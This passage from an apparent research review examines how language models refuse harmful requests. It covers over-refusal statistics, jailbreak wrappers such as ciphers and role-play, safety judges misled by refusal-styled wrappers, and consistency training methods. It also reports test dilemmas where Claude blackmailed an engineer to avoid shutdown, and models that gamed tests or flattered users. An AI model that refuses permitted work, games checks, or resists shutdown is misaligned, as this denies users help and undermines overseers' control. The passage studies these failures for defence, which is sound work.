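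The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which reflects how readily a model refuses. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. Average d′, which measures how well models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across prompt types. With d′ at 2.36, the change in criterion would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions, with a default action for uncertain cases, also made models readier to refuse but did not reliably improve d′.

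The figures for individual models are less certain. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. The main result still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all the models to the same 28 requests. The judge was also weak, agreeing with a human rater on 68.6% of 105 replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most disagreements were about replies that offered a safe alternative.

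System prompts change a model's instructions, not the form of a request, so this study illustrates the method without testing form. Applying the same formulas to Zhang and colleagues' encoded requests gives a different pattern, in which the encoding changed both the models' bias and their ability to discriminate. From plain text to the encoding, d′ falls from about 2.8 to roughly zero for Llama, from 2.7 to 1.6 for Qwen, from 2.7 to 1.5 for Tülu and from 2.0 to 1.0 for Mistral. The criterion also falls in all four models, meaning they became more inclined to refuse.

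The choice of measure can matter a lot. Mistral's harm gap shrank only from 36 to 27 points, yet its d′ halved. In plain text it refused just one harmless request in 100, and d′ is very sensitive to rates that close to zero. The formulas are also based on the assumption that the evidence for harmful and harmless requests is equally spread out. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change d′, so a small shift in d′ is weak evidence that a model's judgment has changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption, but fitting it requires more than one pair of refusal rates.

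### Judges that respond to form

All these measures depend on a judge to label the replies, and judges can respond to form too. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this by adding short wrappers to otherwise unchanged replies. They used 300 harmful replies, 300 refusals, nine wrappers and eight judges. The table shows, for two of the wrappers, the share of correctly labelled harmful replies that a judge relabelled as safe once the wrapper was added.

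| Judge | Brief refusal before the reply | Reply presented as course material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to grade only content | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The harmful text was still there in full, so each changed verdict was an error. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of replies when it judged the same version three times, so chance explains little of the 19.9%. Its usual instructions were already to judge content over tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful details as unsafe. Shorter instructions that asked only about harmful content worked much better.

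These two wrappers add a claim as well as a tone, so they aren't purely stylistic. Wrappers that added only commentary, such as a disclaimer, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some wrappers helped. With a disclaimer in front, Claude recognised ten harmful replies it had previously missed. Neither of the two large effects in the table appeared in any of the 17 replies about malware and hacking. Judges may be steadier on code than on prose, but 17 replies are too few to be sure.

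A judge can learn a spurious cue from its training data just as a chat model can. *When Refusal Looks Safe* examined replies to harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a training set for safety judges, and found no example that combined a refusal phrase with harmful content. Training on these replies would not penalize a judge for treating every refusal phrase as a sign of safety. High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out the problem. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording influenced most of the judges it tested, and that the judges closest to human opinion were not necessarily the least affected.

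The style of a whole reply can also affect whether a judge model flags it as harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a model rewrite 100 replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, and human labels hardly changed. Yet the judge from HarmBench, a standard safety test, missed 36% of the harmful replies in story form, compared with 12% in the originals and 14% in bullet points. In story form, WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 4% to 2%. A model tested with the HarmBench judge could therefore appear safer when asked for stories than for lists, even if its answers were equally harmful.

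Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the size of such errors. If α is the true share of harmful replies, the expected measurement is

expected ASR = (share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Similarly, when one model answers in two forms, a judge that is equally accurate on both could still create a 14-point difference, so researchers need to check both kinds of error against human labels separately for each form.

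## Training on the same request in many forms

If a model refuses harmful requests only in some forms, an obvious fix is to train it on refusals in more forms. SafeStyle does this for styles such as legal documents, and Klerings and colleagues did it for grammar. Both lowered the attack success rate (ASR). But this training also pairs each new form with refusal, so a model can learn to refuse requests because of their form rather than their harm.

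### How a wrapper becomes a spurious cue

Suppose the bakery notices that its assistant refuses to answer questions about the lemon cake but fills in recipe cards for it. The bakery trains the assistant on 1,000 such cards, each paired with a refusal. The assistant could fit this data equally well by learning to keep the recipe secret or by learning to refuse all recipe cards. The second rule may be easier to learn because every card has the same layout. If the assistant learns that rule, it will also refuse to fill in a card for shortbread, whose recipe isn't secret.

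Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with multiple-choice questions and solved it by adding harmless questions in the same layout. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended this remedy to seven kinds of wrapper in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*.

### The same wrappers on harmful and harmless requests

They took 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and put each one into all seven kinds of wrapper, including academic and fictional settings, a hypothetical case and a restriction on the format of the reply. Each harmful request also appeared twice in plain wording with an ordinary refusal, for a total of 5,750 examples. Because every kind of wrapper was used for both harmful and harmless requests, the wrapper alone gives little indication of whether to refuse.

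The model learns to write out the plain request first, and then to give the reply it gave to that plain request before training. For a harmful request inside a story, the training reply restates the request and then gives the model's own refusal. Neither people nor a stronger model have to write the replies.

To find out which parts of this design mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on versions with parts left out. They measured refusals of 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, each altered in five ways (a simple cipher, slang, technical terms and two kinds of persuasion). They measured over-refusal on 1,319 OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are harmless.

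| Training data | Altered harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Harmful, plus plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Harmful, plus wrapped harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Harmful, plus plain harmless requests, with restatements | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Harmful, plus wrapped harmless requests, with restatements | 63.6% | 69.7% |

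Balancing the wrappers didn't reduce over-refusal. Without restatements, adding wrapped harmless requests raised it from 65.6% to 76.0%. Restatements helped more, and combining the two produced by far the most refusals of altered harmful requests. The model trained on the complete design still refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests.

One likely reason is the choice of harmless examples. Alpaca instructions cover everyday subjects, such as reducing air pollution, so a model could tell the two halves of the training data apart by subject. Xue and colleagues had run into the same problem with general instructions.

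The table also can't show whether the model stopped treating wrappers as a reason to refuse, because the study's two tests of over-refusal, OR-Bench and XSTest, use plainly worded requests. Testing this would require harmless requests inside wrappers, which the study used only for training.

### Comparing several versions at once

Ordinary fine-tuning handles each example separately, so it never directly compares a model's responses to two versions of one request. A-GCRT, one of the study's two final training methods, adds this comparison. It uses the logits, which are the numbers a model gives to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Just after the restated request, where the reply proper begins, the method computes a score for each version x:

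s(x) = largest logit of a refusal opening − largest logit of an answer opening

Refusal openings come from phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and answer openings from phrases such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive score means that the model leans towards refusing. Each training step takes three wrapped versions of one request, with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ and mean s̄, and computes two penalties:

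variance term = ⅓ [(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)² + (s₃ − s̄)²]

anchor term = max(0, m − s̄) for a harmful request, or max(0, m + s̄) for a harmless one

The variance term is zero when the three scores are equal. The anchor term is zero when the mean is on the correct side by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 2 and a harmful request gets scores of 3, 1 and −1 in three wrappers. The mean is 1, so the variance term is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and the anchor term is 2 − 1 = 1. The next table compares this case with three others for the same harmful request.

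| Scores | What the model leans towards | Variance term | Anchor term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | Refusing two versions, answering one | 2.67 | 1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | Answering all three | 0 | 3 |
| 8, 2, −4 | Refusing two versions, answering one | 24 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | Refusing all three | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model is perfectly consistent across wrappers, but wrong. In the third, the mean is in the correct range, but the model still answers the request in one wrapper. Only the last row avoids both penalties. If the request were harmless, the last row's anchor term would be 4, because the mean should then be −2 or lower.

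The full method adds 0.3 times the sum of the two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and uses a margin of 5. Qwen trained this way refused 17.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.7% for the original model, and 46.7% of the altered harmful requests. It refused 74.5% of harmless requests when trained with the variance term alone and 48.7% with the anchor term alone.

This result depended heavily on the settings. With margins of 2.5, 7.5 and 10, over-refusal was 29.3%, 49.4% and 61.3%, and a fifth setting gave 40.7%. Only one of the five settings brought over-refusal below the original level. Wu and colleagues had fixed that setting before they tried the others, so they didn't pick it for its score. But they trained with only one random seed, and it's hard to predict what a second run would give when results vary this much between settings.

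During training, the algorithm supplies a correct restatement before the score, but in use the model has to write the restatement itself. The paper doesn't report how often it gets this right. If the model restates a harmful request as a milder one, it could answer the request while following its training exactly.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

The other final method, WIFA-Boost, leaves out the group penalties and fine-tunes the model in two stages. The first stage uses all the wrapped data. The second repeats the harmful examples but replaces the wrapped harmless requests with the 500 plain ones, so the model trains on answering ordinary instructions again. The table compares the two methods' refusal rates in percent.

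| Model and training | Altered harmful requests | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 22.1 | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WIFA-Boost | 63.7 | 56.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, A-GCRT | 46.7 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.5 | 30.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WIFA-Boost | 46.8 | 64.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, A-GCRT | 42.2 | 38.9 | 12.9 |

On Qwen, WIFA-Boost nearly tripled refusals of altered harmful requests but more than doubled refusals of harmless ones. With A-GCRT, the safety gain was smaller, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than the original model on OR-Bench but more on XSTest.

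The methods helped Llama less. WIFA-Boost raised its refusals of altered harmful requests by 16 points and its refusals of OR-Bench requests by 33. With several existing defences, Llama refused more of the altered harmful requests than it did with WIFA-Boost. One of these defences only adds a prompt telling the original model to put safety ahead of other goals. With that prompt, Llama refused 56.3% of the altered harmful requests and 49.1% of the OR-Bench requests, better than with WIFA-Boost on both measures. However, the prompt lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 65.2% to 57.1%, while WIFA-Boost lowered it to 61.1%.

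Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and repeated the training of all three models with harmful requests from a different collection. Both methods increased refusals of altered harmful requests in all six combinations of model and collection. A-GCRT lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench only for Qwen.

### How much of the gain depends on the cipher and the judge

The 22.1% and 46.7% for Qwen are averages over five kinds of alteration, and A-GCRT affected them very differently:

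| Alteration | Original Qwen | After A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cipher | 10.2% | 97.3% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.2% | 20.9% |
| Logical appeal | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Slang | 49.5% | 56.1% |
| Technical terms | 50.5% | 49.8% |

The cipher accounts for about 70% of the average gain. Refusals of harmful requests phrased in technical terms didn't increase, and refusals of the unaltered requests fell from 66.4% to 63.4%.

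The cipher result also depends on which model judges the replies. A larger Qwen model, the original judge, counted 10.2% of the original model's replies to the cipher as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 97.7%. The two judges may have treated garbled or empty replies differently, a common problem with encoded requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average for all five alterations rose from 48.2% to 59.4%, less than half the gain in the main results. Most of that smaller gain came from the two kinds of persuasion. Over-refusal still fell, from 23.2% to 16.6%. There was no such check for WIFA-Boost.

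More encouragingly, training also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on 15 families of attack that the training data did not include. Averaged over the three models, ASR fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. Several of the 15 are role-play prompts, which resemble two of the training wrappers. Questions about the past are less like the training data, and on those Qwen's ASR fell from 29.0% to 4.5% with WIFA-Boost and to 11.5% with A-GCRT. But the improvement was uneven, and one family still succeeded against Qwen 54.0% of the time after A-GCRT. The study also used these forms only for harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse any unusual prompt would have scored just as well.

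General ability declined a little. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than two points with either method. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 89.4% to 82.8% with WIFA-Boost and to 83.7% with A-GCRT. Llama's GSM8K score fell by five to six points, while Mistral's improved.

### Training a model to match its own plain reply

Reusing a model's reply to the plain request comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way on related inputs. Chua and colleagues developed a version called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to stop models from being swayed by hints such as a user's mistaken opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to harmful requests in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

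In BCT, the model first replies to a plain request x₀. Fine-tuning then makes that reply, y, more probable for the wrapped versions of the request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

L = −Σ log π(y | x), summed over the wrapped versions x

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the model's own reply as the target. A developer who changes the refusal policy can therefore generate new targets from the current model instead of rewriting an old dataset.

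Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖h(wrapped request) − h₀(plain request)‖²

where h is the list of activations in the model being trained and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model. The comparison covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because the wrapper's own tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt.

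The researchers wrapped harmful instructions from HarmBench in several kinds of jailbreak and kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. The largest model they trained was a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests, and the other two sets contain harmless ones.

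| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but it also made Gemini answer fewer harmless requests, as the last column shows. The harmless WildJailbreak requests imitate the style of jailbreaks, so they provide the test of wrapped harmless requests that Wu and colleagues lacked. The share of these that Gemini answered fell by 25 points after BCT, about twice the fall on the plainly worded XSTest requests. We would expect this larger fall if Gemini had partly learned to refuse requests because of the wrapper, since every training pair was harmful.

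The evidence for this is limited because the two sets contain only 105 and 86 requests. The increase in over-refusal also varied between models. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut the ASR on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell only from 93.3% to 90.5%. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal, and they expect that adding harmless examples would do so. They also found milder settings for Gemini that made it somewhat less safe but led it to refuse fewer harmless requests.

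ACT barely affected answers to harmless WildJailbreak requests, but it improved safety on Gemini much less than BCT did. The two methods also changed the model differently. In a related experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT taught the model to give the same reply to both versions of a prompt, but its internal activity for the two versions became less similar. A model can therefore learn to respond consistently without representing the two requests more alike.

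### Scoring the model's own replies

BCT trains on fixed replies, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write its own reply to the wrapped request at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token of that reply. The difference for token t is

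δ_t = log π(y_t | earlier tokens, wrapped request) − log π₀(y_t | earlier tokens, plain request)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the bakery's assistant begins its reply to a recipe card with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.8. The frozen copy, which sees only the plain question about the secret recipe, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02. The difference is log(0.8/0.02) = 3.7, and training makes that opening less likely. If the assistant had begun with "Sorry", at a probability of 0.1 against the copy's 0.9, the difference would be −2.2 and training would make the opening more likely.

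The study used 100 harmful requests with role-play rewrites for training and another 100 for testing. Both methods brought the ASR on ready-made attacks close to zero. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and allowed each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table shows the ASR for these attacks and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. OPCT is the on-policy method.

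| Model | ASR: original / BCT / OPCT | Mathematics: original / BCT / OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 16.9% / 0.0% | 89.2% / 87.6% / 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% | 80.8% / 57.4% / 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 90.6% / 6.8% / 88.4% |

The on-policy method was safer on both Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT also reached zero, but the model could hardly do mathematics afterward, so that result is weak evidence about its judgment. The on-policy method also weakened Qwen3-8B, which lost more than 20 points in mathematics and fell from 57.1% to 37.9% accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

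The comparison isn't entirely even, because BCT ran with a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of the damage it did. Han and colleagues also write that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse too much, but they give no over-refusal rates for any of the models they trained against jailbreaks. An ASR near zero could therefore come partly from a general tendency to refuse anything framed as fiction or role-play.

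### When the plain reply is wrong

Consistency training treats the model's reply to the plain request as correct. If that reply is harmful, the BCT loss is lowest when the model gives the same answer to every wrapped version. This case is the row −1, −1, −1 in the earlier table of scores, where the model answers all three versions and the variance term is zero. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by removing every pair in which the model had answered the plain request. That filter keeps the training from spreading a harmful answer to the wrapped versions, but it can't correct the model's answer to the plain request.

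Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without such a safeguard. They made 108 open models that misbehaved in known ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models were sycophantic, meaning they confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. ACT raised the rate of this behaviour by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, although the BCT result was not statistically significant. Other models exploited flaws in tests instead of doing the task. ACT reduced this misbehaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

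Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that stay the same across prompts and weakens erratic ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple habit that works nearly everywhere, while each way of cheating on a test works only on some tests. Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy in Gemini and Gemma with the same methods. Africa and Mani attribute the different results to the starting models, because Gemini and Gemma usually answered plain questions properly, whereas their own sycophantic models often misbehaved on those too. Sycophancy changed by an average of −0.2 points in models that had already had ordinary assistant training, compared with +19.8 points in models that had not.

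Most of these experiments concern honesty, but one check used a standard set of harmful requests. After consistency training, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, as He and colleagues found, so the consistency objective may not have caused the increase, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

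Consistency training can still cause problems when the model's reply to the plain request is correct, because the text around a request sometimes matters. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods to resist hints in multiple-choice questions. The models learned to give hints less weight but not to judge whether they were right. They followed wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. On the same questions, the two drops differed by −2 to +7 percentage points.

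The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. Among hints of similar strength, ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when the hint came before the answer options and by 17% when it came after them.

These experiments contain no harmful requests, but a similar failure would matter for refusals. A wrapper by definition leaves the content of a request unchanged, but nothing in a real prompt marks which text is wrapper and which is content. If someone asks for a cake recipe and adds that it is for a guest with a nut allergy who mustn't find out about the almonds, the addition makes the request harmful. A model that has learned to disregard the text around the basic request could miss the harm.

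### Rewriting a request before judging it

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change what it reads. The guardrail that Broomfield and colleagues propose works in three steps:

1. A rewriting model turns the input into a plain English instruction without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the plain version.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input.

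In the bakery example, the first step would turn a blank recipe card into "Tell me how to make the lemon cake", which the assistant already refuses. A shortbread card would pass, and the customer would still get a completed card because the last step uses the original card. SafeKeep, the safeguard for agents, similarly has the model judge a request with its tools described in plain text.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which also did the rewriting. They used two kinds of attack that hide parts of a request in images, along with harmless requests in the same two formats.

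| System | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| With NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative | 7% | 42% |
| Judgment of the rewritten version alone | 14% | 6% |

The last row counts only the check on the plain version. The check let through 14% of the harmful requests, but GPT-4o refused some of those when it saw the original, which lowered the figure for the whole system to 6%. GPT-4o's own refusals also account for most of the harmless requests that the system turned away. Unlike most results for trained defences, these figures come from harmful and harmless requests in the same unusual forms. However, there were only 90 harmless instructions, and the comparison covers one model and two kinds of image.

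The method depends on a faithful rewrite. If the rewriter leaves out the detail that makes a request harmful, the main model approves the milder version and then answers the original with the detail still in it. If the rewrite is overly suspicious, the main model refuses a harmless request. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects, because a weaker one might not understand an input that the main model can follow. Answering the rewrite instead of the original would prevent the first error, but the customer who sent a recipe card would get a paragraph back.

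## Training on reasons, consequences and the answer itself

The same refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that", fits any harmful request, so training a model to give it to requests in more forms doesn't teach the model what makes a request harmful. Developers have also tried training on reasons why a request is harmful, on predictions of what an answer would lead to, and on scores for the answers themselves. All of these should tie refusal more closely to content. But few of the experiments use matched pairs, and most of the evidence comes from harmless requests that sound harmful and from standard jailbreak collections.

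### The stock refusal and the reason behind it

Refusals in safety datasets often combine a stock statement with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. If the bakery's assistant replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. The lemon cake recipe is a trade secret", the first sentence is the statement and the second is the rationale. Kim and Kim trained models on each part separately.

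They took 256 harmful requests with refusals from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* collection and had Llama 3.3 70B edit the refusals into several versions. They then fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of test requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while the XSTest and OKTest requests only sound harmful.

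| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Rationale in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |

With the statement removed, the model answered 71% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 39%. Naming the requested action in the rationale raised this to 80%. There were also a few more harmful answers. Mistral-7B answered 8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on rationales that named the action, compared with none after training on the usual combination.

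The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the XSTest figure fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the single stock refusal with 15 different ones raised the figure only to 55%. A plausible explanation is that when all refusals open with the same words, the model can predict that opening from any feature harmful requests share, including vocabulary. A rationale about counterfeit money, by contrast, has to start with words that depend on the request.

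In another experiment, the researchers deliberately created a spurious cue by adding the stock statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word, about a fifth of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model later answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, such as questions about taking photographs, compared with 88% for a model trained on rationales alone. Models trained with the statement attached to a different word still answered at least 88% of these requests. The result was less clear for "money", because the share of harmless "money" requests answered fell whichever word the researchers had chosen.

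On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama gave harmful answers 25% of the time after training on stock statements alone, 21% with both statements and rationales, and 20% with rationales alone. For Mistral, the figures were 27%, 16% and 15%. Rationales therefore seem to give some protection against unusual prompts, while dropping the stock statements mainly reduces over-refusal.

### Reasons that carry over to distant cases

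Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. In its fictional dilemmas, Claude could reach a goal by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. No user makes a harmful request in these dilemmas, so they bear on refusal only indirectly, but they test whether training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

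| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data (tokens) | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of Claude doing the right thing in very similar dilemmas barely helped. The researchers then got replies with more ethical reasoning by giving Claude extra instructions, which they removed before training. This reasoning is the explanation in the reply itself, because they had turned off the model's private reasoning.

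The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. It worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on test-like dilemmas hadn't reduced misalignment in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in other situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

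Most of the benefit of the advice data came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. The rewriting may also have changed the replies' tone or caution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues bears more directly on form. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the training on harmful requests used chats without tools. The researchers kept the user requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster during training. Rodríguez and colleagues had found that the mere presence of tools lowers refusals in open models, so a similar mix might help there too.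 But Kutasov and colleagues report the effect only on the dilemmas, and they changed the system prompts and tools together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI had already taught its o-series reasoning models to think about safety before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, in which the models learn the text of written safety policies and work out how they apply to a request. In the o1 system card (2024), OpenAI credits this method for o1's ability to reason about safety policies in context.

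Yuan and colleagues explain how the examples are made. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developer then trains a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer but leaves out the policy, so the model has to recall it. After that, the developer trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

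OpenAI's o3 had this training, yet it answered one wording of a technical request and refused another. In the published extracts of its reasoning, o3 treats the first wording as an engineering calculation and mentions no policy. For the second, it cites the rule against instructions that help someone build or use a weapon and concludes that it must refuse.

The policy contributed to the inconsistency because it required the model to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model can follow such a rule carefully and still treat two wordings of the same request differently, because the rule covers how the request looks as well as what an answer would enable.

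### Sorting requests by apparent and real risk

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, argue that jailbreaks and over-refusal have the same cause. Models respond to language that sounds risky and pay too little attention to what would happen if they answered, a failure that the paper calls consequence-blindness. To measure it, the researchers built 600 requests, each with a background sentence that sets the apparent risk and a question that sets the real risk. With the bakery's secret recipe as the stand-in for a harmful subject, the four types look like this:

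| Background | Question | Apparent risk | Real risk | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to ruin the bakery. | How does it make the lemon cake? | High | High | Refuse |
| I'm planning a birthday party. | How does it make the lemon cake? | Low | High | Refuse |
| I want to ruin the bakery. | How do I make shortbread? | High | Low | Answer |
| I'm planning a birthday party. | How do I make shortbread? | Low | Low | Answer |

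The second and third rows are the informative ones because a model that judges by tone gets both wrong. The study tested 12 open models on these mismatched requests. The harm gap in the next table counts every unanswered request as a refusal.

| Model | Harmful but mild-sounding: answered | Harmless but alarming: refused | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 20% | 38% | 42 |
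| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 43% | 35 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 18% | 57% | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 18% | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% | 8 |

Models that answered fewer harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones, as we would expect if they differed mainly in their refusal threshold. But the gaps range from 8 to 42 points, so some models were much better than others at judging the request rather than its background.

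The paper concludes that reasoning makes the problem worse, mainly by increasing over-refusal. The two versions of Qwen3-30B fit that description, but the DeepSeek models refused fewer than one in ten of the harmless requests and failed by answering most of the harmful ones.

Whether a model should ignore the background is also debatable. If a customer announces a plan to ruin the bakery, a cautious assistant might reasonably decline to help with anything. If apparent intent counts as content rather than form, some of the "over-refusals" in this test are correct.

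### Training a model to predict consequences

The next step was to train models on consequences directly. Wu, Quan and colleagues collected harmful and harmless prompts, including many harmless ones that sound dangerous, and had a large Qwen3 model reason about what would follow from answering each. This gave 4,000 examples. Two comparison sets used the same pool of prompts, one with general reasoning about safety and one with only the final replies. The results on the mismatched requests were:

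| Model and training | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harm gap (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.6% | 26.0% | 13.4 | 0.37 |
| Replies only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 16.4 | 0.55 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 25.5 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 30.1 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 70.1% | 17.3% | 12.6 | 0.42 |
| Replies only | 8.7% | 74.2% | 17.1 | 0.71 |
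| General safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% | 22.5 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 20.0% | 51.3% | 28.7 | 0.81 |

(The harm gaps and d′ values follow from the paper's two error rates.)

Training on replies alone made both models much more likely to refuse but only slightly widened the gap. Training that included reasoning about consequences more than doubled the gap and gave both models their highest d′, which suggests a real improvement in judgment. The paper's claim that this training reduces over-refusal is true only compared with the other two kinds of safety training. Compared with the original models, over-refusal doubled for Qwen and tripled for Mistral.

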